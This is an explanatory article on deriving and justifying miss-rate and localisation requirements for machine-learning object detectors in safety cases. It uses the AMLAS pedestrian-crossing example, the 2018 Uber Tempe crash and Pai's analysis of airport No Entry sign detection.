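# Justifying detection requirements for machine-learning perception in safety cases

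## What is a detection requirement, and why does it need justifying?

A detection requirement states what a machine-learning object detector must find, how often it may miss it, and how accurately it must locate what it finds. Such requirements matter wherever a machine acts on the detector's output before a person checks it. Driverless cars are the main example in the literature, but aircraft, industrial machines and medical imaging devices raise similar issues. Developers write the requirements, test the detector against them, and use the results in a safety case, the document in which they argue that the whole system is acceptably safe. A good test result supports that argument only if the requirement has a real connection to safety, so developers also have to explain where its numbers come from.

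### What an object detector reports

An object detector takes in a camera image, or a point cloud (the set of distance measurements that a laser scanner returns), and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a class name, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and usually a confidence score. Image classification is simpler because it assigns one label to a whole image. Object detection has to predict the class and the box together, as *YOLO26* (2026), a review of one detector, explains. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector as a function from camera images to sets of boxes, and calls one image with its boxes a frame. A car's detector processes many frames a second, so a pedestrian who stays in view for five seconds gives it dozens of chances to be right or wrong.

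Training and testing both need a reference, which human annotators provide by drawing a box around each object of interest in the images and naming its class. The box and class together form a label. Engineers often call the labels "ground truth", although annotators make mistakes.

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the labels. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

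IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

Suppose an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high around a pedestrian, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6.

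Testers typically count a detection as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5, according to *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for finding weaknesses in vision models. The box in the example passes. Had it been 20 pixels off, the overlap would have been 2,000, the union 6,000 and the IoU 0.33. The testers would then have recorded both a false alarm (a reported object that is not there) and a miss (a real object that the detector does not report), even though the detector had clearly responded to the pedestrian. What counts as a miss therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold, and how closely a high overlap score relates to safety is a separate question.

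Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. If annotators have marked 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 186 of them, its recall is 0.93. A detector could raise its recall by filling every image with boxes, so testers also count false alarms. Localisation error is the difference between an object's reported and true position or extent, measured in pixels on the image or centimetres on the ground. In the first example above, it was 10 pixels.

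### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

Safety engineers start from the whole system. The *STPA Handbook*, a hazard analysis manual, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. One of its examples is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from terrain and other obstacles. Brake failure and failure to detect a pedestrian are possible causes of a hazard in this sense, rather than hazards themselves.

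Inverting the hazard gives the safety requirement that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles. This requirement doesn't mention bounding boxes or cameras, so somebody has to work out what it requires of the detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an intermediate requirement that when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This requirement still has no metric, so a later step has to turn "identify" and "correct position" into numbers.

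Any such requirement applies within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the system is designed to work. For example, when Uber tested automated cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it limited them to routes it had already mapped and to speeds of up to 45 mph. It ruled out heavy rain and snow but allowed driving at night.

A safety case contains claims (the car is acceptably safe in this ODD; the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough), evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as the regulation's basis.

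### From a detector error to a crash

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes how a flaw in a model can lead to an accident. Limits in the training data or model design leave the model with a weakness. The weakness stays hidden until a triggering condition, such as an unusual posture or low sun, causes the model to give a wrong output. Later software may still catch the error through a redundant calculation or a plausibility check. Otherwise, the planning software works from a false description of the road, and the vehicle brakes late or not at all.

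On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software classed her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

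The system tracked her until the impact, but it misclassified her and so predicted the wrong path. The car had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 metres away, travelling at 44.8 mph. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, from which we can calculate a stopping distance of about 42 metres. The detector was only one cause. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to deactivate the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and found that the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

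On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi failed to detect the rider at all and started to move, but did not touch them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Zoox vehicles moving at less than 0.5 m/s could fail to detect a person lying right next to the vehicle.

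Many misses have no such consequences. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. The danger also depends on how long the failure lasts. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left, and the errors become dangerous when they persist over several frames, long enough for the car to begin turning in front of an oncoming vehicle.

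### Why a learned detector has no full specification

With conventional software, engineers can usually write down what the program should do and treat any departure as a defect. They can't do this for pedestrian detection, because nobody can list the combinations of pixels that make up a pedestrian. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues note in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* that this difficulty makes machine learning attractive, because the model infers the task from examples. However, it also means that testers have no specification to check the model against. Since every learned detector errs on some inputs, a requirement of zero errors would rule out all of them.

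Burton concludes that safety requirements for such a model must be constraints that allow bounded deviations from the ground truth. Even a simple requirement like "detect a pedestrian in the road" must then specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many errors in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

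Burton also gives the general form of the result. Let A stand for the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the vehicle, and G for the guarantee that the detector must fulfil. Ideally G would hold for every input that satisfies A. No one can prove that for realistic systems, so a probability takes its place:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ T

The detector must behave as G requires on at least a share T of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weighted by how often each input occurs in the ODD. Somebody has to choose G and T and give reasons for both. Errors of the same kind can differ widely in their effects. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70. The strictest limit on misses is also not always the safest, because a detector that reports more objects tends to raise more false alarms, and fear of false alarms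 led Uber to delay its braking.

### Three questions about one requirement

In a study of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the detector must report pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. A safety case that relies on this requirement has to show that 50 cm is the right limit, that the detector keeps to it, and that the test data represent the operational design domain (ODD). It is easy to present evidence for one of these claims as if it also proved the others.

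Whether a 50 cm limit on position error is the right requirement depends on the rest of the car. If the planning software stops only for people in the roadway, a 50 cm error could place someone who has just stepped off the kerb back on the pavement, and the car would drive on. Software that also stops for anyone within a metre of the kerb would still stop despite the same error. The requirement is also incomplete. It needs a separate limit on misses, because a missed pedestrian has no reported position to measure. Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to check such a requirement, expert review and simulation of a system that meets it. For the 50 cm limit, the simulation would have to include errors of the full 50 cm in the worst direction.

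Published work has often skipped this step. Salay and colleagues cite an earlier safety-case template with two sample claims, one that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and the other that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the 87% affects the crash rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly notes that a survey of safety requirements for learned components does not specifically address how to derive those requirements from safety objectives for the whole system.

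Testers can measure whether the detector meets the requirement by running it on labelled images and counting how many pedestrians it places within 50 cm of their true position. An average error of 20 cm would not be enough, because a few errors could still be as large as two metres. Testers also have to decide what "true position" means, since a body has width. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that annotators record the part of the pedestrian closest to the roadway. If annotators marked the middle of the body instead, the same detector would get a different score. The way annotators settle disagreements over labels can also change the score substantially. The same guidance cites a medical study in which an unchanged model's errors fell by 30%, in relative terms, when three retinal specialists adjudicated the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

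**Do the test data represent the ODD?** Suppose a detector places 99% of pedestrians within 50 cm by day and 80% by night. It scores 98% on a test set with 5% night images, but would score only 93% in an ODD where 30% of the pedestrians appear at night. The testers measured correctly but gave day and night the wrong weights, and Burton warns that nobody can know the right weights perfectly for something as complex as automated driving.

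Test data that match the ODD's proportions may still contain hardly any of the rare critical cases. Burton and colleagues ask for test data that are both representative and capable of exposing faults. In their experiment, they took a network trained to recognise pedestrians, identified internal features that responded mainly to the lower body, and masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian. The activation rates of these features fell from 80–85% to 25% or less. The experiment measured activations, not misses, so it does not show that the network would overlook a person behind a parked car. But it gives testers a reason to include pedestrians with hidden legs specifically, not just partly hidden pedestrians in general.

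Some conditions are so rare that developers may not think to test them. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that obscured an active fire scene. Zoox then recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, as Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the company had experienced no other such event. A test set in proportion to its ordinary driving would probably have contained no such smoke.

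## How is a hazard turned into requirements on a detector?

Engineers at Bosch and the University of York set the 50 cm limit in the pedestrian-crossing example. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts with a requirement on the whole car and derives requirements for its detector, training images and labels. It gives a reason for each number, so readers can check whether the number follows. Five months later, the York group reused the example in AMLAS, its general method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component.

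### The AMLAS method

AMLAS has six stages. Developers define the scope of the safety case, write safety requirements for the learned model, specify and collect data, train the model, verify it on data kept apart from development, and install it in the system and test it there. Each stage produces one part of the written argument, for which the guidance supplies a template. Developers can return to an earlier stage after a bad result. If verification reveals misses in fog, for instance, they may need more foggy images or a different requirement. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the web page where York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers the guidance, lists safety cases for a satellite wildfire detector, a pedestrian emergency braking system and software that advises doctors on treating sepsis.

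Safety engineers develop the requirements in the first two stages. They take a requirement on the whole system, ask how the learned component could cause the system to break it, and allocate part of it to that component. Hawkins and colleagues want the wording at this point to be independent of technology. For example, a component must identify pedestrians at the crossing whether it uses a neural network or hand-written rules. The requirement on the component can be less strict if the rest of the system provides a safeguard, such as a separate radar that can also stop the car or a clinician who checks every result of a cancer-screening model. The engineers must also allow for human weaknesses, since people who supervise automation tend to trust it too much.

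Next, the engineers translate the allocated requirement into properties that developers can train and test for. They need performance requirements, such as placing an object within 5 pixels of its actual position, and robustness requirements, such as finding a person in any pose. They must also record why the translation is sound and which parts of the original requirement it leaves out.

AMLAS does not check the requirement it starts from. Its argument template includes an explicit assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers have correctly identified what the component must do, and the evidence for that belongs in the whole vehicle's safety case. A detector can therefore pass all six stages and still be unsafe if those engineers overlooked something.

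*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector. The calculation starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car encounters over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the logic of the decision software then determine how many frames the detector must find the sign in, and the car's speed and braking determine how far away the detector must find it.

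The sequence is sensible, and engineers could do a calculation at each step, but Paterson and colleagues give only the resulting requirements, not the values used to derive them. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a rate just under 1% would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the car would depend on later software to filter out false detections.

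They then replace all three limits with a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a single score that combines misses, false alarms and the overlap between boxes. They acknowledge that to justify this threshold, engineers would have to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the three original limits. This is difficult because a model can offset extra misses with fewer false alarms and still score 0.90.

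### From "Ego shall stop" to three numbers

Gauerhof and colleagues consider an automated car, called Ego, approaching a pedestrian crossing in a British town in daylight. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws boxes around the people in them. Their requirement for the car is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." They do not address the opposite requirement, that the car should not stop without cause.

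From this they derive three performance requirements on the detector:

- With the car 50 metres away, it must find everyone on or close to the crossing and place them correctly.
- In a video sequence, it must not miss an object in more than one frame out of five.
- It must report each pedestrian's position to within 50 cm.

"Close" means within one metre of the crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that everyone in that zone is about to cross, which they call conservative. They also assume that anyone farther away will not cross before the car arrives.

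### Do the reasons support the numbers?

Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the shortest distance at which the car can decide to stop and still brake comfortably. They assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that takes off about 20 km/h every second on a damp road, and conclude that the car needs around 50 metres. On those assumptions it needs only half as much. It stops in three seconds, and its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s:

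8.33 m/s × 3 s = 25 m

Without braking, the car would travel 50 metres in three seconds (16.7 m/s × 3 s). The figure may come from this calculation, but the paper does not include it.

The discrepancy makes the requirement stricter, so it is not dangerous in itself. The extra 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds at full speed, and a real car would need some of that time to process images, confirm a detection over several frames and build up brake pressure. But Gauerhof and colleagues do not say how much of the margin is for these tasks, so readers cannot tell how much is spare.

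The margin also depends heavily on the braking rate. Losing 20 km/h per second is a deceleration of 5.6 m/s², which is harder than comfortable braking. Uber's software in Tempe treated anything above 7 m/s² as an emergency. If the car braked at a gentler 3 m/s², it would need 46 metres to stop, and the margin would shrink to about 0.2 seconds.

The one-metre zone also excludes some people who could reach the crossing before the car. The car takes three seconds to cover 50 metres at full speed, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 metres. Someone four metres from the crossing when the car is 50 metres away can therefore get there first, but comes within one metre of it only after about 2.1 seconds. By then the car has 14 metres left and needs 25 to stop. Engineers could widen the zone or have the software predict where people are heading. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest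 prediction, but only as a way to avoid stopping for people who are walking away.

The paper gives two reasons for tolerating one miss in five frames. The car's computer has limited power, so the detector may not process every object in every frame, and the next component in the chain ignores changes that last for a single frame. At 60 km/h the car moves only 56 cm between frames, so an isolated miss has little effect. These are good reasons to tolerate isolated misses, but they would support a limit of one in four or one in ten equally well.

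The wording also doesn't specify how testers should count misses. If the limit applies to every run of five consecutive frames, two misses can never be adjacent, and the next component will ignore each one. If it applies to the average over a three-second approach, the detector could miss 18 consecutive frames out of 90, and the car would travel ten metres with no report of the pedestrian. Only the stricter reading fits the reasons Gauerhof and colleagues give.

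The paper justifies the 50 cm limit in one sentence, which says that an error of that size was assessed as leaving a sufficient safety margin. It does not describe the assessment. Under the paper's own definition, a person 80 cm from the crossing counts as close, but a detector that meets the requirement could report that person at 1.3 metres, and the car would drive on. The car is only certain to stop for people within 50 cm of the crossing. To protect everyone within one metre, the planning software would have to react to anyone reported within 1.5 metres. Fifty centimetres may well be a workable limit, but it is an expert judgement, and a safety case that uses it should present it as one.

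### The requirements meet the JAAD data

Two further requirements cover robustness. The detector must perform in every situation within the ODD, and it must cope with defined faults such as a scratched camera lens. To make this possible, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 requirements on the images and labels, including limits on the size of the labelled boxes. They compared these requirements with JAAD, a public dataset of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe.

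| What the data had to include | What JAAD contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings of the types found on UK roads | No UK locations and no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button signals) | Not met |
| The kinds of pedestrian who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, no variety of skin colour and no umbrellas | Not met |
| Images in a format like the car's own, from a similar camera position | Compatible resolution, with the camera just below the mirror instead of above it | Met |
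| A sufficient range of weather, light and pedestrians | Snow and rain, but no fog, sunset or running pedestrians | Partly met |
| Distances up to those at which the car must decide | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car | Not met |
| Partly hidden pedestrians | Some examples | Partly met |
| The effects of sensor faults | No examples | Not met |
| Accurate labels | Little information on how annotators drew or checked the boxes | Unknown |

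The shortfall in distance matters most, because the main requirement concerns people 50 metres away. JAAD's pass on image format looks generous. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote that requirement partly because lenses differ in distortion and colour errors, yet they accepted JAAD on resolution alone, and they note elsewhere that its videos came from consumer cameras. They conclude, as they had expected, that a public dataset like JAAD cannot satisfy the requirements, but that engineers can still use one to explore and refine them.

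They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate. Raising a detector's confidence threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so this measure averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm levels. The result was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 7.96% for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels. These figures describe one small network from 2020 and don't show what detectors can do today.

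The difference between small and large pedestrians still matters for the 50-metre requirement. How tall a person appears in the image depends on the lens. If the camera had a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees across its 1,280 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall would appear about 47 pixels tall at 50 metres, and a child would appear smaller. Both would be below the smallest size in the test, although the detector has to find them at that distance.

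The scores don't test the other two numbers either. A miss rate over separate images can't show whether the detector misses the same pedestrian in more than one frame out of five. JAAD's labels follow each person from frame to frame, but Gauerhof and colleagues had no suitable software for this test and left it for future work. They also report no position errors in centimetres.

### People who cross elsewhere

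To keep their scenario concrete, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people cross the road only at the crossing. They state this openly, and it is acceptable in a worked example, but a similar omission in a real vehicle's design contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018. Uber's system made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

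The software predicted paths partly from the goals it assigned to objects. For example, it might assume that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a mid-block crossing from the person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman in Tempe as one.

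Uber had good reason to expect such crossings. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. The company trained its operators to prepare for jaywalkers but had not given the software a corresponding function. The NTSB concluded that anyone testing in a city should anticipate the risk.

A detector that consistently recognised the woman as a pedestrian might have allowed the software to work out her path. But a requirement like the one in the crossing study would not have applied to her, because she was not on or near a crossing. The car could still have hit her even if the detector had met that requirement. Under AMLAS, the omission would lie in the vehicle-level requirements, which the method assumes to be correct.

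Adding the assumption to the ODD would not solve the problem. Gauerhof and colleagues expect the car to switch to a fail-safe or manual mode when it meets a situation outside its ODD. This can work for conditions the car can check in advance, such as whether it is on a mapped route, but not for the behaviour of other people. By the time the car detects someone crossing elsewhere, that person may already be in its path.

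The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber later changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block and keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. This is encouraging evidence for the new design, although Uber ran the simulation itself. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the missing allowance for jaywalkers contributed to the crash.

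### How typical is the crossing study?

Few published studies go even as far as this one. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for learned components and links them to requirements on the whole system. Much of the research on requirements and machine learning is about using AI to manage requirements, and most of the work on requirements for learned models ignores the larger system.

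Shahbeigi and Hawkins also criticise AMLAS, which they say explains what engineers have to demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing a requirement, judging whether it is adequate or tracing it back to its source. Hawkins co-wrote both AMLAS and the crossing study, so this criticism comes from one of the method's developers. Paterson and colleagues, also at York, list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements among their open questions. In aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* identifies the same gap in current guidance.

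Recording which requirement came from which does not close this gap. One method in the survey combines six modelling techniques and links their related elements in a matrix, but does not discuss the reasons for the links. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding satisfaction arguments, which explain why a system that meets the lower-level requirements will also meet the higher-level one. For the 50-metre distance, such an argument would have to include the braking calculation, so a reviewer could see that the calculation gives 25 metres.

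Researchers have since published more quantitative derivations. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method for dividing a system-level safety requirement among components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result according to each participant's average contribution.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is, by its own account, the first detailed case study of its kind. It covers a model that finds lane markings so that a car can stay in the centre of its lane on a US highway. The car must leave its safe area at a rate of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. From this limit, the paper derives the requirement that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres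 for more than 143 consecutive frames.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then calculate that the model's classifications must be correct at least 97.3% of the time, but set the requirement at 88.9%, which permits about four times as many errors. They say they balanced the calculated figure against protections elsewhere in the system and the results of offline tests. They do not show how those protections make up the difference, and they leave the full derivation to a later paper.

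## How often may a detector miss an object?

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives an acceptable miss rate from an aircraft safety objective. Under European guidance, developers should link a model's metrics to the safety assessment in this way (*AI Safety*, 2025). The detector in Pai's paper looks for No Entry signs, which mark areas of an airport that a taxiing aircraft must not enter, and the system warns the crew when it finds one. Pai concludes that the detector may miss a sign in up to 10% of images. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses in successive images are independent.

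The example comes from an earlier case study, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The study assessed an autonomous braking system that uses a neural network to read camera images. Pai keeps most of the study's numbers but considers only the alert to the crew, not the automatic braking.

### From a severity class to a limit per sign

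Aviation engineers grade each possible failure by the worst effect it could credibly have. A "minor" failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, and the safety objective for it is an average probability of at most 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) per flight hour. A missing alert counts as minor here because pilots already look for the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted.

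A detector's development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development process must be, depends on what the aircraft does with the detector's output. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann assigns a similar runway-sign classifier level D if it only informs the pilot, level C if it can also trigger emergency stops, and level A or B, the two strictest, if an autonomous aircraft relies on it. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) adds that the choice between A and B depends on the category of aircraft.

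Even for pilot assistance, the minor grade depends on pilots continuing to look for signs after the alert is installed. The AMLAS guidance warns that people supervising automation tend to come to rely on it. If pilots did so, a missing alert would matter more and 10⁻³ would be too lenient.

The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. The design has no backup channel, so the crew receives no alert if the flight warning system or the braking controller malfunctions, other hardware fails, or the detector does not confirm the sign. The probabilities of these failures roughly add up, so each can be only part of the total allowed for a missing alert.

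For an average flight of four hours, the objective of 10⁻³ per hour amounts to 40 in 10,000 per flight. The detector's misses may account for a tenth of that, or 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai keeps this budget from the earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues so that the two are easy to compare, but corrects the fault tree above it. The earlier study treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting system, but an alert can also fail to appear while every component is working, because the detector did not recognise the sign.

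An aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so the allowed probability of a miss is halved from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Pai describes the halved figure as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but it works as a limit per sign, because two signs, each with a 2 in 10,000 probability of being missed, add up to the 4 in 10,000 allowed for the flight.

A fault tree normally assigns failure probabilities to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. A trained detector always gives the same answer to the same image, so whether it fails depends on which images it receives. Pai therefore defines its failure probability as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each occurs. Others had proposed similar steps. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggested carrying an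 upper bound on a classifier's error rate into the probability of a hazard. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use fault trees to divide a system's target among its components, then estimate the probability that a trained model misclassifies a random input.

### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

The system does not alert the crew on the strength of one image. It collects the detector's answers for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection, in any order. Pai takes the number 12 from Dmitriev and colleagues without repeating their derivation, but lists the values behind it: a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.43 m/s), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, braking at up to 6 m/s², and a detection range of 85 metres. Those are enough to reconstruct the window:

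- Distance covered while the pilot reacts: 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 m
- Braking distance: 15.43² ÷ (2 × 6) = 19.8 m
- Distance left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 m
- Time left for detection: 18.9 ÷ 15.43 = 1.2 s

A detector that processes about ten images a second would process twelve in 1.2 seconds. Pai does not state the rate, but ten a second is plausible, and the window is consistent with the other values.

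It is also sensitive to the assumed reaction time and braking. If the pilot took four seconds to react instead of three, only 0.2 seconds would remain, enough for two images. Braking at 4 m/s², perhaps on a wet surface, would leave about 0.6 seconds and six images. At 3 m/s² the aircraft would need 86 metres to react and stop, so even a detector that recognised the sign at once would be too late. The braking value is described as the aircraft's maximum, and a safety case would have to show that crews can achieve it in all taxiing conditions.

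### How 99.98% per sign becomes 90% per image

With a limit of 2 in 10,000, the system must confirm at least 99.98% of the signs it meets. Pai requires 6 detections out of 12, so the alert fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more images. Let p be the probability of a miss in any one image. If p is the same for every image and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

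P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses, which is 792 for seven misses. At p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The terms for eight or more misses bring the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. The total reaches the limit when p is about 0.124.

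A recall of 90% per image is enough to reach 99.98% over twelve images because the detector needs to succeed in only half of them. At a miss rate of 0.1, it misses the sign in 1.2 of the 12 images on average, and if the misses are independent, it is very unlikely to miss the sign in seven or more. Pai therefore requires a recall of at least 0.9 per image, slightly stricter than the 0.876 that the formula allows.

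The allowable miss rate depends strongly on how many detections are required. The formula would allow a miss rate of about 0.173 if the system needed 5 detections out of 12, but only about 0.083 if it needed 7. Pai's range for these settings, taken from a graph, is slightly higher, from 0.087 to 0.177. With seven detections required, a miss rate of 0.087 would give a failure probability of 2.5 in 10,000, just over the limit.

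By contrast, the safety objective has little effect on the permitted miss rate. If the alert were so critical that its limit was 100 times stricter, at 2 in a million per sign, the permitted miss rate would only halve, from 0.124 to about 0.062, with the same window and 6 detections required. A reviewer should look closely at the assumption that lets a twofold improvement in the detector produce a hundredfold gain in safety.

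The margin at 0.1 also depends on the flight lasting four hours. Aircraft meet No Entry signs while taxiing, so a longer flight adds hours to the average without adding signs. If the budget per flight shrinks in proportion to the flight's length, a one-hour flight with two signs has a limit of 5 in 100,000 per sign, which leaves the detector no margin.

The requirement for a recall of 0.9 also does not specify a distance, although the twelve images come from between 85 and 66 metres, where the sign looks smallest. Suppose a detector misses 20% of signs in that zone and 2% at closer range. It misses about 6% of signs over images spaced evenly along the whole 85 metres, so it meets the requirement. But its failure probability between 85 and 66 metres is 0.0039, nearly 20 times the limit.

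Pai also counts a detection as a hit only if its bounding box and class label are correct.

### Why the earlier study allowed 19%

Dmitriev and colleagues arrived at a much looser limit for the same system. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image and required 5 detections. They used a Poisson distribution, which sets no maximum on the number of events in a period, and acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. Pai considers their justification weak.

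The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when each event is rare, but misses at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2 are not rare. It assigns some probability to 13 misses in a window of 12 images, which is impossible, and it overestimates the probability of high counts. For a miss rate of 0.1, it puts the probability of seven or more misses at 2.5 in 10,000, five times the binomial figure.

Replacing the binomial with the Poisson should therefore have made the requirement stricter. With 5 detections required and a limit of 2 in 10,000, the direct Poisson calculation allows a miss rate of only about 0.13, so the choice of distribution alone does not explain the figure of 0.19.

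Requiring 5 detections instead of 6 raises the binomial limit from 0.124 to 0.173, which accounts for most of the difference. The rest may come from the budget. At a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 in 10,000, which matches the budget per flight before it is halved for two signs. The match may be a coincidence, but a detector that only just met the earlier requirement would fail twice as often as the halved budget allows, even if its misses were independent.

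### When the misses come together

At ten images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots moves only 1.5 metres between images. The sign grows by less than a third in the image over the whole window. If glare, dirt or an unusual background causes the detector to miss the sign in the first image, it will probably cause the detector to miss it in the second and the twelfth too.

In the extreme case, the detector finds each sign either in all 12 images or in none. If it misses one sign in ten, its recall over all images is 0.9, exactly as required, but the crew receives no alert for those signs. The failure rate is then 0.1 per sign, 500 times the limit. Twelve images give no more protection than one in this case, so the recall per image would have to be 99.98% to meet the limit.

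Real detectors will fall between this case and full independence. The table shows how quickly the failure probability rises as misses cluster. Recall is 0.9 in every row, and the system requires 6 detections out of 12.

| How the misses are spread | Probability of no alert, per sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, at 0.1 in every image | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Miss rate varies moderately between signs (correlation of 0.1 between images) | 0.008 | 40 times |
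| 5% of images for nine signs in ten, 55% for the tenth | 0.053 | 260 times |
| Every image for one sign in ten, none for the others | 0.1 | 500 times |

The second row uses a beta distribution, a standard model for a probability that varies between cases, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.095. Even this weak correlation raises the failure rate far above the limit. In the third row, the tenth sign might be one that the aircraft approaches in low sun. Misses are still independent within each approach, but the bad condition is not visible in the overall average.

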